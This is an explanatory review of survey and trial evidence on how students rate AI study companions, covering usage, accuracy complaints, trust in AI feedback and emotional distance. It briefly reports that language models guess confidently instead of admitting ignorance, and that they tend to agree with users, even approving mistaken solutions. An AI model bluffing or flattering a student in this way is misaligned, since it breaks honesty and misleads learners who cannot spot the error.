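# Students' experience of AI study companions: high approval alongside complaints about accuracy and emotional distance

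## What an AI study companion is and what students say about it

An AI study companion is a conversational AI system that a student uses repeatedly for explanation, practice, feedback or planning. The student types a question in ordinary language, gets a reply in ordinary language, and can ask follow-up questions. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, in which 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work.

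Students who have used an AI study companion mostly approve of it, calling it helpful and saying they would use it again. Many of the same students also report that its answers were wrong, irrelevant or lacking in detail, and that using it felt like dealing with a machine. Both reactions already appeared in a 2021 classroom trial in Ghana, described below, before ChatGPT was released.

### What students use it for

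Explanation comes first. Of the UK undergraduates, 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work, 49% had used AI to summarise an article, and about 40% had used it to suggest research ideas or structure their thoughts. American figures look similar. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* draws on about 3,800 students surveyed in October 2025. It gives 64% who turn to AI daily or weekly for help with coursework they do not understand, and 60% who check answers with it that often. (Only 57% of all the students used AI for coursework at least weekly, so the two higher figures presumably describe AI users and not everyone surveyed.)

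Many people also use AI to practice. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people of all ages test what they know. When adolescents in *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) picked their goals from a list before a chat session, 82.9% wanted step-by-step examples, 71.1% wanted practice problems, 69.7% wanted a check on their understanding, and 11.8% wanted just the final solutions. During the chat, however, they seldom asked the tutor to verify anything.

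Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, collected 2,078 chat logs from 821 students in six courses at the Technion in Israel. About half of the students' messages concerned the task or the subject, roughly 30% concerned something the AI had already written, and about 20% concerned the student's own work. Most messages asked for an explanation or a solution. Requests about the student's own work, which include requests for feedback, were more common in courses with open-ended writing than in mathematics. The proportions are approximate because a language model (GPT-5 mini) sorted the messages and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human coders.

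Planning is the least documented of the four uses, and some of the evidence concerns a hypothetical product. Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein (2026), in *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?*, asked 926 students at the University of Zurich in April 2024 about a companion that would stay with them across courses and semesters and could, for example, propose study schedules. When the students listed benefits in their own words, "time" came up 168 times and "planning" 74 times. They wanted an efficient academic assistant and showed much less interest in emotional support.

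### General-purpose chatbots and course chatbots

Much of this use involves general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were not built for a particular course. They will explain a proof, but they will also do a student's homework. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) notes that the team behind ChatGPT concedes the standard version can serve as an "answer machine". OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added study settings in which the chatbot replies with guiding questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's version at launch consisted of extra written instructions to the existing model, with no retraining.

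A course chatbot is a chatbot that an institution or teacher sets up for a particular course, usually with the course's own materials. O'Regan and Kokaram (2026) describe a typical case in *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*. In spring 2025 they gave 43 master's students at Trinity College Dublin a chatbot that could draw on the course's lecture slides, transcripts, announcements and code. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model they chose partly for its low cost, and they instructed it to lead students step by step "instead of just stating the answer".

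The distinction between general-purpose and course chatbots matters when interpreting complaints. A general-purpose chatbot may run on a much stronger model but still get the lecturer's notation or the exam format wrong because the student never supplied them. A course chatbot has those details but often runs on a cheaper model.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Course chatbots usually get at their materials through retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which the system first finds relevant passages in a stored collection and then writes its answer from them. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) lists examples from courses in databases, programming and data mining. The Trinity system worked like this:

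1. Software cut the course materials into short passages, in the case of lecture slides about one slide each.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turned each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database stored the lists.
3. When a student asked something, the embedding model converted the question into numbers as well, and a search (helped by ordinary keyword matching) picked out the ten most relevant passages.
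4. The system put those passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model wrote an answer with references to the slides or pages.

A teacher can add this week's lecture and the chatbot can use it at once, because this procedure doesn't retrain the language model. The references also let a student check the answer against the source.

The method can fail in several ways. A vaguely worded question can retrieve the wrong passages, and the right passage may contain only part of what the student needs. A language model still writes the answer, and it may not follow an instruction to use only the retrieved passages. For example, Alsafari, Atwell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards effective teaching assistants*, told theirs to answer from the supplied context "and not from your own knowledge".

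### Why a language model can state a falsehood fluently

A plausible but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tracing hallucinations to the two stages of training.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur everywhere. An arbitrary fact, such as a little-known person's birthday, follows no pattern, so if it appears once or never, the model has little to learn from. The model has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

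Kalai and colleagues' mathematical argument compares writing with sorting. In the sorting task, the model labels each statement in a mixture as valid or wrong, where half are valid and half are plausible errors. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus correction terms. These terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. A related rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

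The second stage is supposed to correct such habits. But developers judge their models largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in a written exam. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another source of error. Developers also tune models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, a chatbot may approve a mistaken solution that a student presents confidently.

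Retrieval helps because it gives the model the rare fact, but it does not eliminate errors. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers systems with search and retrieval. Their examples come from models of May 2025, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often a current chatbot errs.

### Three ways an answer can fail

Students' complaints mix several faults that need separate names. Suppose an introductory statistics course asks for a one-sentence conclusion, using a 5% threshold, and a student writes, "I failed the last quiz. My lab result has p = 0.03 and I don't know what to write about it. The test is on Thursday."

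The chatbot might reply that there is a 3% chance that the hypothesis of no effect is true. This is a common misreading. The figure means that if there were no effect, data at least this extreme would turn up about 3% of the time. The reply fails on accuracy, which is whether the chatbot's statements are correct, as judged by an expert or an answer key. A statistician could mark it wrong without knowing anything about the student.

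Or the reply might give only the textbook definition, "the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed". This is correct, but the student still doesn't know what to write. To be adequate, a correct answer must also be complete, relevant to the course and pitched at the student's level. In *Supporting Student Decisions on Learning Recommendations* (2024), teaching experts judged several chatbot texts to be "not wrong" but of little value to students. In a milder case, Alsafari and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo chatbot was asked how software can extract relations among entities from a text. It described supervised machine learning correctly but left out four other families of methods that the course covered.

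Now suppose the reply is correct and complete, and even includes a model sentence for the lab report, but ignores the failed quiz or offers only a stock phrase about how stressful exams can be. The student may feel that nobody was there. Emotional disconnect means that students report the chatbot is mechanical, does not understand them or cannot care about them. In self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, the missing element would be relatedness. No expert can detect this fault from the text alone, because another student might read the same reply and be glad that it kept to the statistics.

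Questionnaires often don't make these distinctions. In one item of the Trinity survey, students rated whether the chatbot's answers were "helpful and informative", and a student could have given a low mark because an answer was false or because it was correct but not useful.

### Approval and complaint in one early study

*The impact of a virtual teaching assistant (chatbot) on students' learning*, by Essel, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, evaluates KNUSTbot, a chatbot at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. It shows the whole pattern of high approval alongside complaints about accuracy and emotional distance. The study is dated but still useful: it came out in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and uses data gathered between April and August 2021.

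The 68 participants were final-year students learning the web languages HTML and CSS in a multimedia programming course. All attended the same classes. For questions outside class, 34 used a WhatsApp group connected to the chatbot, where no instructor stepped in, and the other 34 used a WhatsApp group with the instructor. A week after the 16-week trial, the lead investigator held focus groups with the chatbot users and asked about their good and bad experiences. The researchers then sorted the replies under headings.

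| What the students said | Students (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend the experience for more courses | 27 | 79.4% |
| Preferred the chatbot to the usual interaction with instructors | 20 | 58.8% |
| Praised immediate feedback | 15 | 44.1% |
| Praised ease of use | 10 | 29.4% |
| Too little detailed interaction | 20 | 58.8% |
| Inability to think in depth | 11 | 32.4% |
| Outdated or irrelevant answers | 3 | 8.8% |

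At least 13 of the 34 students both recommended the chatbot and complained of thin interaction, since 27 recommended it and 20 made that complaint. The overlap between recommending the chatbot and having some complaint is probably larger. The counts for the three complaints add up to exactly 34, as do those for the four kinds of praise, which suggests that Essel and colleagues recorded one good point and one bad point for each student. If so, everyone who recommended the chatbot also named a fault, and the 8.8% for outdated or irrelevant answers includes only the students for whom that was the main complaint.

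One student described "asking for one thing and getting an answer about a different topic", and another reported broken links. Essel and colleagues summed up the complaints by writing that the bot offered no in-depth learning and that "the human element was missing". Yet one student said that at one point using the bot felt like chatting with the instructor.

Students may have praised the chatbot partly out of politeness, because the lead investigator had compiled the questions behind it and also ran the focus groups. They were also used to late replies from instructors, or none, so they highly valued a quick answer. The chatbot group averaged 81.1 out of 100 on the final test, against 65.2 for the other group, but the "pre-test" covered general digital literacy, so comparing scores on the two tests does not measure a gain in the same skill.

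Most of the complaints stem from how KNUSTbot produced its answers. Essel and colleagues built it with FlowXO, a tool that needs no programming, and gave it about 1,000 stored "intents" (types of question) and "entities" (details that narrow a question down), drawn from eight years of student queries. The software matched each message to an intent and sent the reply attached to it, rather than using a language model to write one. Two different questions that matched the same intent therefore got the same answer, and a question nobody had foreseen got a poor match or none. The bot's encouragement came from another 70 stored phrases, such as "Hi super programmer".

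A current companion writes a new reply to each message, can take earlier messages into account and can reword an explanation on request. This removes the main cause of KNUSTbot's repetitive answers. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), a student praised a programming tutor because "parts of my own code were taken into account", which a stored reply could not do. The typical error is now a made-up fact, which KNUSTbot could not produce, although it could send a stale or irrelevant reply.

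Students' complaints about depth have persisted with newer chatbots. *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026) reports a crossover study from autumn 2025 in which students worked with both a teacher and a chatbot based on a language model. On average, they rated the quality of the teacher's responses at 4.50 and the chatbot's at 3.17. The chatbot was quick and good at supplying documents, but it sometimes failed to interpret complex or unfamiliar questions.

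### Kinds of study and what each can answer

Most evidence on approval comes from Likert items, statements that respondents rate on a fixed scale. The Trinity survey included "I found the AI Teaching Assistant beneficial in supporting my learning in the course", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers usually report the mean, which can only be interpreted if the length of the scale is known. The Zurich students' mean rating of their willingness to use an AI companion was 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, which indicates mild interest because the midpoint is 4. The same mean on a five-point scale would indicate near-unanimous enthusiasm. Many questionnaires take their items from the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts use from how useful and how easy to use people find a tool. These items measure acceptance, meaning a student's stated approval and intention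 to use the tool, so a tool can score highly even if it gives many wrong answers.

Other methods answer other questions:

| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Large survey | How many students use AI to study, for what, and with what worries? |
| Questionnaire after a course with its own chatbot | Do students who used this chatbot approve of it and want to keep it? |
| Interviews and written comments | What do students mean by "unhelpful" or "impersonal"? |
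| Analysis of chat logs | What do students type, as opposed to what they say they want? |
| Marking of answers by experts or against a key | How often is the chatbot wrong? |
| Study of students faced with wrong answers | What share of the errors do they notice or report? |
| Experiment with random assignment | Does changing one feature, such as a warmer tone, change how students feel? |
| Tests before and after study, both without AI help | How much did the students learn? |

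## Large surveys of students who use AI to study

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published a survey of students' AI use every year since 2024, with sponsorship from Kortext, which makes study software. The poll of 1,054 UK undergraduates cited earlier is the 2026 edition, which the polling firm Savanta ran in December 2025. Stephenson and Armstrong report results weighted by characteristics such as gender, type of institution and year of study, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

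In that poll, 95% of students had used AI in at least one way during the academic year, compared with 92% in the 2025 edition and 66% in the 2024 edition. This includes much more than study companions, because the question covered AI use for any purpose, with options such as automatic captions, translation and help with editing. The share who selected "Generating text e.g. ChatGPT" fell from 64% to 56%. Stephenson and Armstrong do not know why, but suggest that students may be turning to more specialised tools.

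### Approval in general

Stephenson and Armstrong also asked, for the first time, how "the use of generative AI has impacted your student experience". Of the students surveyed, 49% said it had made their experience better (9% significantly and 40% somewhat), 35% saw no significant impact, and 16% said it had made their experience worse, including 3% who chose "significantly worse".

Stephenson and Armstrong sorted the written explanations from the 16% into six themes: harder assessments, fear of a false accusation of cheating, unfair advantages for other students, damage to skills, isolation, and job prospects. None of the themes is about wrong or irrelevant answers. A student who never uses a chatbot can still be worse off because the exams got harder. The favourable comments are mostly about the tool itself, which explains things, saves time and is available at any hour.

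The best early baseline comes from Sweden. Stöhr, Ou and Malmström (2024), in *Perceptions and usage of AI chatbots among students in higher education*, analysed 5,894 questionnaires that students filled in between 8 April and 5 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. At that point 35.4% used ChatGPT regularly and another 27.6% used it rarely. The students could agree or disagree with each statement, or choose "don't know/prefer not to say":

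| Statement | Agree | Don't know | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall, I have a positive attitude towards the use of chatbots in education" | 55.9% | 12.7% | 31.4% |
| "I am concerned about how AI-chatbots will impact students' learning in the future" | 54.2% | 12.3% | 33.5% |
| "The chatbots I use make me more effective as a learner" | 47.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| "The chatbots I use improve my study grades" | 17.3% | 42.3% | 40.4% |

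Since the first two shares add up to 110%, at least 10% of the students were both positive and concerned. But the concern was about the future of learning, so even a student who had never seen a wrong answer could share it. Students who used ChatGPT more were much more likely to say that chatbots made them effective learners (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match) and somewhat less likely to be concerned (−0.30). A single survey can't show whether using chatbots leads students to approve of them or whether students who expect little from chatbots avoid them.

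Sweden's 55.9% in 2023 and Britain's 49% in 2025 can't be compared to show that students have become less positive. The Swedish figure measures attitudes towards chatbots in education, while the British figure measures the effect on students' own experience.

Approval tends to look higher when a survey asks only AI users about a single task. A working group of student delegates at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran a survey in the winter of 2025–26 and got 359 replies. Brouet (2026), in *Students' love-hate relationship with AI*, reports that over 90% used AI for coursework. Around three-fourths of these users found it effective for explaining course material, and two-thirds found it effective for help with weekly homework problems. One student wrote that they would look the information up themselves if they had the time.

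The newest figures come from *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), which surveyed students at Dartmouth College and, through the research company College Pulse, a national sample of 1,003 students at four-year US colleges. The national responses were collected from 10 to 23 September 2026. According to Dartmouth's published summary (2026), 61% of the national sample used AI to explain difficult concepts, and 52% said that working back and forth with AI produced better results than they or the AI would achieve alone. But 84% said that using AI for writing can hurt the development of students' writing skills. At least 36% must therefore have held both opinions, which are compatible because AI may improve a student's current essay while hindering their development as a writer.

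### Students put off by false results

The HEPI series has one question that bears directly on accuracy. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) asked 1,041 undergraduates about "reasons which make you less likely to use AI tools for your studies". "Getting false results / hallucinations" came second at 51%, just behind the fear of being accused of cheating at 53%. Stephenson and Armstrong asked students the same question a year later, and 35% chose the false-results answer, which was worded the same way.

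A fall of 16 percentage points is too large to be chance, because random variation between two samples of about a thousand students each would rarely exceed about 4 points.

However, Stephenson and Armstrong had added three reasons to the list of answers, such as the view that people have oversold the benefits of AI, and students could tick as many as they liked. The percentages add up to an average of about 2.9 ticks per student in 2025 and 2.8 in 2026. Students may tick about three boxes regardless of the list's length, which would leave fewer ticks for each reason on a longer list. If the new reasons had drawn ticks evenly from all the old ones, the share of students choosing false results would have dropped from 51% to about 43%. It fell to 35%, so a good part of the decline is probably real.

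It is harder to say what declined. Models may have made fewer mistakes in December 2025 than in December 2024. Students may also have learned to check answers, or come to regard the occasional falsehood as normal and stopped letting it put them off. Other deterrents became less common too: the fear of an accusation of cheating fell from 53% to 42%, and discouragement by the institution from 31% to 21%. This suggests that some of the change was a general loss of inhibition about AI. (Worry about the environment went the other way, from 15% to 23%.)

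Freeman also asked users of generative AI how often their tools produced hallucinations, defined as false results. In December 2024, 8% answered "very often", 30% "quite often", 39% "rarely" and 12% "never". Among students who gave an opinion, about 43% said "often" in both that survey and the one a year earlier. The share of all users who said "often" rose from 28% to 38% over that year, as "don't know" answers fell from 35% to 12%. The 2026 edition gives no later figure.

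A newer King's College London poll of about 1,000 university students, part of a wider study of public attitudes, shows that students still run into errors. *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 85% of the students who used AI had found some problem with its output. The most common problems were factual errors (37%) and made-up material such as invented sources or statistics (31%). Only 15% said they always checked the output and 28% usually did, while 19% rarely or never did. The 85% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots err, because a student who has found one false citation in two years counts towards it as much as one who finds them every day. But it does make it unlikely that fewer students are put off merely because they no longer encounter errors.

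### Helpful feedback that students trust less

The clearest evidence that students separate usefulness from reliability comes from a survey at four Australian universities: Monash, Deakin, Queensland and the University of Technology Sydney. *Comparing GenAI and teacher feedback* (Henderson, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 6,960 students about feedback on their academic work. The survey ran from August to October 2024, according to Open Forum's *How students use* (2025), a summary from inside the research project. AI feedback could mean suggested edits, additional ideas or a list of a draft's strengths and weaknesses, usually from popular tools such as ChatGPT.

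About half the students, 49.7%, had sought such feedback from AI, and they rated both AI and their teachers for helpfulness and trustworthiness. The widely quoted figures, that 84% found AI feedback helpful, 60% trusted it and 90% trusted their teachers' feedback, are correct but do not describe all 6,960 students. Student Voice AI's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more* reports that the trust percentages come from the 3,328 students who had used AI feedback and compared it with their teachers'. All the students surveyed already used AI for study in some way.

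| Source of feedback | Somewhat or very helpful | Somewhat or very trustworthy | Very trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.9% | 60.1% | 9% |
| Teachers | 82.2% | 90.5% | 41% |

The exact figures for helpfulness come from FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*, and those for "very trustworthy" from Monash University's *Riding the Tiger of AI Feedback*. AI and teacher feedback are nearly tied on overall helpfulness, but teachers are clearly ahead in "very helpful" ratings. Both sources report that about 24% of students called AI feedback "very helpful". For teacher feedback, FE News reports 41.3% and Monash University 60%.

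Among students who compared AI and teacher feedback, 83.9% found AI feedback helpful and 60.1% found it trustworthy. For teacher feedback, more students found it trustworthy than helpful. Between 24% and 40% of the students must have found AI feedback helpful but not trustworthy. The lower figure is the difference between the two AI ratings, and the upper figure is everyone who did not call AI feedback trustworthy. Most of those who trusted it did so only "somewhat" (about 51% of students, compared with 9% who chose "very").

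It is reasonable for students to find feedback on a draft helpful without trusting it. They can see that a suggested sentence reads better, or that a counterargument is worth a paragraph, and ignore the rest. Trust matters for claims they can't check, such as whether the essay meets the marking criteria. The students' comments fit this reading. They described AI feedback as quick, plentiful and easy to understand, and some felt it was less risky to ask a chatbot than a teacher. They also found the feedback less reliable, less specific and based on a weaker understanding of the assignment. One student was sceptical because the AI "appears to confirm some thoughts I have", which is a sensible worry because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

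Students who avoided AI feedback gave more varied reasons. According to Open Forum, 28% of them did not know it was possible, another 28% did not trust AI, and 23% objected to using it because of their personal values. Since distrustful students often avoided AI feedback, trust across all the AI users in the sample was probably below 60%.

"Trustworthy" can refer to accuracy, expertise or good intentions, so the 60% does not estimate how many answers students believed were correct. The result also reflects the AI feedback available at the time. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) quotes the survey paper's caution that very few of these students would have experienced AI feedback based on their course or assignment materials. A course chatbot given the marking criteria could remove one of the main complaints, and newer models could reduce others.

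### An academic assistant more than a friend

Of these surveys, only the University of Zurich's asked about a long-term companion. Martínez Moreno and colleagues described a hypothetical "AI Buddy" to students, whose willingness to use it averaged 4.79 out of 7 but varied widely (standard deviation 1.86). Students in business, economics and informatics averaged 5.29, and those in theology and religious studies averaged 4.21.

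They preferred to use the Buddy for editing and proofreading, reference management and academic advice, and were less interested in using it for social networking and discussion. Their willingness to use it had no measurable correlation with how much they valued studying or socialising with classmates on campus, and a very weak negative correlation with wanting to attend lectures (−0.08) and to use the library's books (−0.11). This suggests that if the students saw the Buddy as a possible substitute for anything, it was for a source of information.

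The students' written concerns were mainly about privacy. Software counted the word "data" 508 times, "protection" 248 times and "privacy" 124 times, against 42 for "answers". These counts are of words, not students, and anyone who wrote "data protection" added to two of them, but the difference is still very large. While 80.0% of students would have let the Buddy see their academic schedule, only 52.5% would have shared their academic records and 12.2% their browsing history.

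Asked which skills matter when using AI, 57.7% of these students put critical thinking in evaluating answers first, so accuracy is unlikely to have been a minor issue for them. The count for "answers" was probably low mainly because the companion was hypothetical. Students could worry about what it would do with their personal data, but it had never given them a wrong answer or a cold reply. The survey therefore measures interest in an idea, not satisfaction with a working system.

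Students can also intend to use a tool because they feel pressure to, so where pressure is common, a high score for intention to use overstates how much they like it. In Zurich, 58% said they would feel compelled to adopt the Buddy if others were gaining an advantage from it, though only 27% believed its users would have one. In the American national sample, 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did. At EPFL, however, 85% reported little or no pressure to use AI for coursework.

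Only a minority of students use AI for company. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 15% of UK undergraduates had used it for "friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness", a broad category that includes anyone who asked for advice. They also found that 8% had used counselling or therapy provided solely by AI. While 21% said that AI made them feel less lonely, 20% said it made them feel more lonely and 59% said it had no effect. Some of those who felt less lonely wrote that AI kept them company. Some students whose experience had become worse felt that AI encouraged people to study alone.

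In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey of American students, 55% said they would never trust AI with personal or social decisions, and 63% said the same of medical or health decisions (Whitford, 2026, *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*). A majority of the same sample used AI to explain difficult concepts. Many students evidently accept explanations from a chatbot they would not confide in, so a complaint that it feels impersonal does not necessarily mean it is a poor study tool.

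### Who answers, and what they can know

The surveys differ a good deal in how students came to take part.

| Survey | When students answered | Students | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stöhr and colleagues, Sweden | April–May 2023 | 5,894 | Open link shared through universities and social media |
| Martínez Moreno and colleagues, Zurich | April 2024 | 926 | University email lists and a prize draw; 3.3% of all students |
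| Henderson and colleagues, Australia | August–October 2024 | 6,960 | Invitations from four universities; about 5% of those invited replied |
| Stephenson and Armstrong, UK | December 2025 | 1,054 | Polling firm, weighted results |
| Brouet, EPFL | Winter 2025–26 | 359 | Invitation from student delegates |
| Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, US | September 2026 | 1,003 | College Pulse's student panel, weighted results |
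| Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, Dartmouth | From June 2026 | 1,201 | Email and a $20 gift card; about 25% of undergraduates |

The EPFL response rate is unclear because Brouet prints the number of students invited as "12,00". The rate was about 30% if that means 1,200 and 3% if it means 12,000.

Low response rates matter because people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose that half of all students trust AI feedback, but those who trust it are twice as likely to reply. The survey will then show 67% trust, however many replies it collects. A margin of error of 3 points covers only random sampling error, not this bias. Weighting corrects the balance of men and women or of first-years and third-years, but it can't make up for the indifferent students who didn't reply.

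Comparisons within one set of respondents are more reliable than the individual percentages. The same Australian students rated AI at 60% for trust and teachers at 90%, so having too many AI enthusiasts in the sample would, if anything, have narrowed the gap. Trends are also fairly reliable when the same firm asks a similar sample the same question each year, as Savanta did for the 2025 and 2026 HEPI editions. Comparisons with the 2024 edition are slightly less reliable because UCAS, the British university admissions service, ran the poll that year.

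Similar differences between groups of students appear in different countries. In Sweden, students of technology and engineering used chatbots most and worried least, while those in the humanities and in medicine were less positive. At Dartmouth, 70% of science students said that AI deepens understanding, against 48% in the arts and humanities, and differences by field were about twice as large as differences by year of study. A chatbot trial in an engineering course therefore starts with more receptive students than one in a history course, regardless of the chatbot's quality. Differences by gender are smaller. Swedish men were more positive than women, and in Freeman's poll false results put off 53% of women and 48% of men. The best data for such comparisons may come from a study, described by Kapoor, of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the US.

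Students may also misreport their own behaviour. In the American national sample, 11% said they used AI to solve problem sets without taking time to understand the answer, but 49% said their peers did. For copying and pasting AI text with little editing, the figures were 8% and 50%. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that some students hide their own cheating, but that students may also overestimate how often others cheat, or report the worst behaviour they have seen. The figures for using AI to explain difficult concepts nearly match, at 61% for themselves and 58% for peers, so reports of ordinary study use look more dependable. However, a gap can appear even when students are asked only whether they use AI. In an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates described by The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools and 90% thought the average student did.

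Even if students answer honestly, these surveys can't measure accuracy. Students can report only the errors they notice, and people learning a subject are badly placed to notice them, so measuring error rates requires experts or answer keys. The questions also group many systems together. A British student who ticked "false results" in December 2025 might have been thinking of the free version of ChatGPT, a paid one, Microsoft Copilot or a tool for summarising textbooks, and might have last seen a false result the day before or two years earlier.

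## Surveys of students after a course with its own chatbot

In surveys of students after a course with its own chatbot, all the answers are about the same system and the same teaching materials. But most of these surveys have fewer than 50 respondents, and the people who run them often built the chatbot.

### The Trinity assistant and MoodleBot

O'Regan and Kokaram launched their motion picture engineering assistant in week 7 of the spring 2025 semester and kept it online for seven weeks. They added new lecture materials two to four times a week, which took about an hour each time. All 43 students had anonymous access and could choose whether to use it. They sent 1,889 questions, about 44 per student.

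At the end of the course, 36 of the 43 students (84%) filled in a survey for 1% of their grade. On average, they rated the assistant 4.22 out of 5 for benefiting their learning and 4.19 for giving helpful and informative answers.

O'Regan and Kokaram had adapted three of their questions from an evaluation of MoodleBot so they could compare the two chatbots. *An LLM-Driven Chatbot in Higher Education for Databases and Information Systems* (2025) describes MoodleBot, which also uses retrieval-augmented generation and was built for a bachelor's computer science course at a German university. Its 30 respondents rated it 4.4 for helpful and informative answers. They rated their willingness to use it in future courses at 4.23, compared with 4.08 at Trinity.

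With so few respondents, the 0.2-point gap in helpfulness could easily be chance. The true difference could lie anywhere from about 0.2 points in Trinity's favour to 0.6 in MoodleBot's. The two groups also used their chatbots in different circumstances. Trinity's students had assignments due, while MoodleBot's testers were 46 volunteers who had already completed the course, which has more than 700 students. These volunteers sent an average of only 3.5 messages each. Students who have completed a course are better able to spot wrong answers but have less need of the chatbot's help.

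Neither group wanted to give up human tutors. When asked whether they would prefer the chatbot to a real tutor, Trinity's students averaged 2.78 and MoodleBot's averaged 2.7. O'Regan and Kokaram changed the answers to a scale from "never" to "always", which makes the two figures harder to compare. On that scale, a score near the middle means the preference depends on the situation.

### Written comments and exams at Trinity

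O'Regan and Kokaram also sorted the replies to the survey's open question by tone. They counted 11 as positive, 14 as positive with reservations, 5 as neutral or describing limited use, and 6 as negative or sceptical. So 25 of the 36 students were broadly positive, but more than half of those had reservations.

Students liked getting help with topics they had not fully understood in lectures, and finding a particular fact without searching the slides. Four students criticised the answers, with complaints ranging from vagueness to incorrect information. Several others worried about becoming dependent on the assistant or losing the motivation to learn deeply.

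The four complaints can't be treated as an error rate, because nobody formally checked the assistant's accuracy and the lecturer only tried out a few key questions. O'Regan and Kokaram later found that one cause of poor answers was short follow-ups such as "what is the main reason", which gave the search too little information to retrieve the right passages. The assistant also could not interpret images, a serious gap in a course about moving pictures.

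No recorded student comment describes the assistant as cold or impersonal, but the survey had no question about this. The open question covered exams, difficult topics and reasons for not using the assistant. One student saw an advantage in talking to a machine: "Sometimes I have loads of dumb questions, that's when it becomes more helpful."

Opinions were most divided about exams. In the second of three open-book exams, students could consult the assistant and their notes, but no other chatbot. They asked the assistant 564 questions during that exam, about 30% of their total over seven weeks. The survey item on whether the assistant had enhanced their exam experience, compared with relying on notes or memory, got the highest score, 4.44, and 32 of the 36 students agreed with it.

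Yet when asked whether open-book exams should allow the assistant, 14 said no, 12 said yes and 10 gave no clear answer. At least 10 students must therefore have opposed something they said had improved their exam. They feared that it would weaken the motivation to master the material, or reward less conscientious classmates. One student had used it "mainly so that I'm not disadvantaged by everyone else using it." Some suggested limiting the number of questions or deducting marks for each one. A companion paper, *Implementing an AI Teaching Assistant for a Class in Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), calls the students "skeptical" about exam use, which slightly overstates a 14 to 12 split.

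Students averaged 52.5% in the exam with the assistant, against 53.5% and 52.3% in the two without it. The lecturer had designed the exam with the assistant so that students could not simply look up the answers, so these marks don't show that the assistant was useless.

### The Walter trial in law

In *Evaluating the integration of generative AI chatbots in Higher Education*, Mwanga describes a 2023 trial of "Walter", an AI study buddy for online law students at the University of London. Walter answered questions using teaching documents that tutors had uploaded, and it also set quizzes. The supplier, Noodle Factory, disclosed little about the underlying model. The project had begun with an older kind of chatbot, before the release of ChatGPT.

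Up to 51 students answered a survey before the trial and up to 38 answered one afterwards. Mwanga does not say how many students were enrolled. Of the 35 who answered a question about use, 29 had tried Walter. Ratings were high: 85% were satisfied or very satisfied with its performance, 84% said it had improved their learning experience, and 88% would definitely or probably recommend it. (The percentages for the last question fit a total of 34 people, five more than said they had used Walter, so a few recommendations may have come from students who never tried it.)

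The comments were harsher. One student wrote that Walter "gives false and half info about the cases", a serious fault in a subject where arguments rely on earlier cases. Others said that it repeated their question, copied from the module guide or had no answer. Thirteen students, about 41% of respondents, answered the question about difficulties, though at least one reported no problem. When asked what they would improve, students wanted more accurate answers, more case law and references to sources. But one user estimated that Walter had given "cogent and coherent responses" about 95% of the time.

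Before the trial, 70% of respondents expected Walter to understand their questions and give helpful answers. Afterwards, 78% said it had understood their questions. These figures do not show that Walter exceeded expectations, because the later question did not cover helpfulness, Mwanga could not match individual students across the two surveys, and students put off by Walter had little reason to fill in the second one.

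In the first survey, 43% of students said they preferred human teachers to an AI study buddy, 43% were neutral, and 14% disagreed. The second survey did not repeat this question, so it can't show whether using Walter changed students' preference for human teachers. Its only mention of a wish for human contact is in the closing comments, where one student wrote that "Students would instead benefit from better (human) support and improved resources."

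### Ratings after very little use

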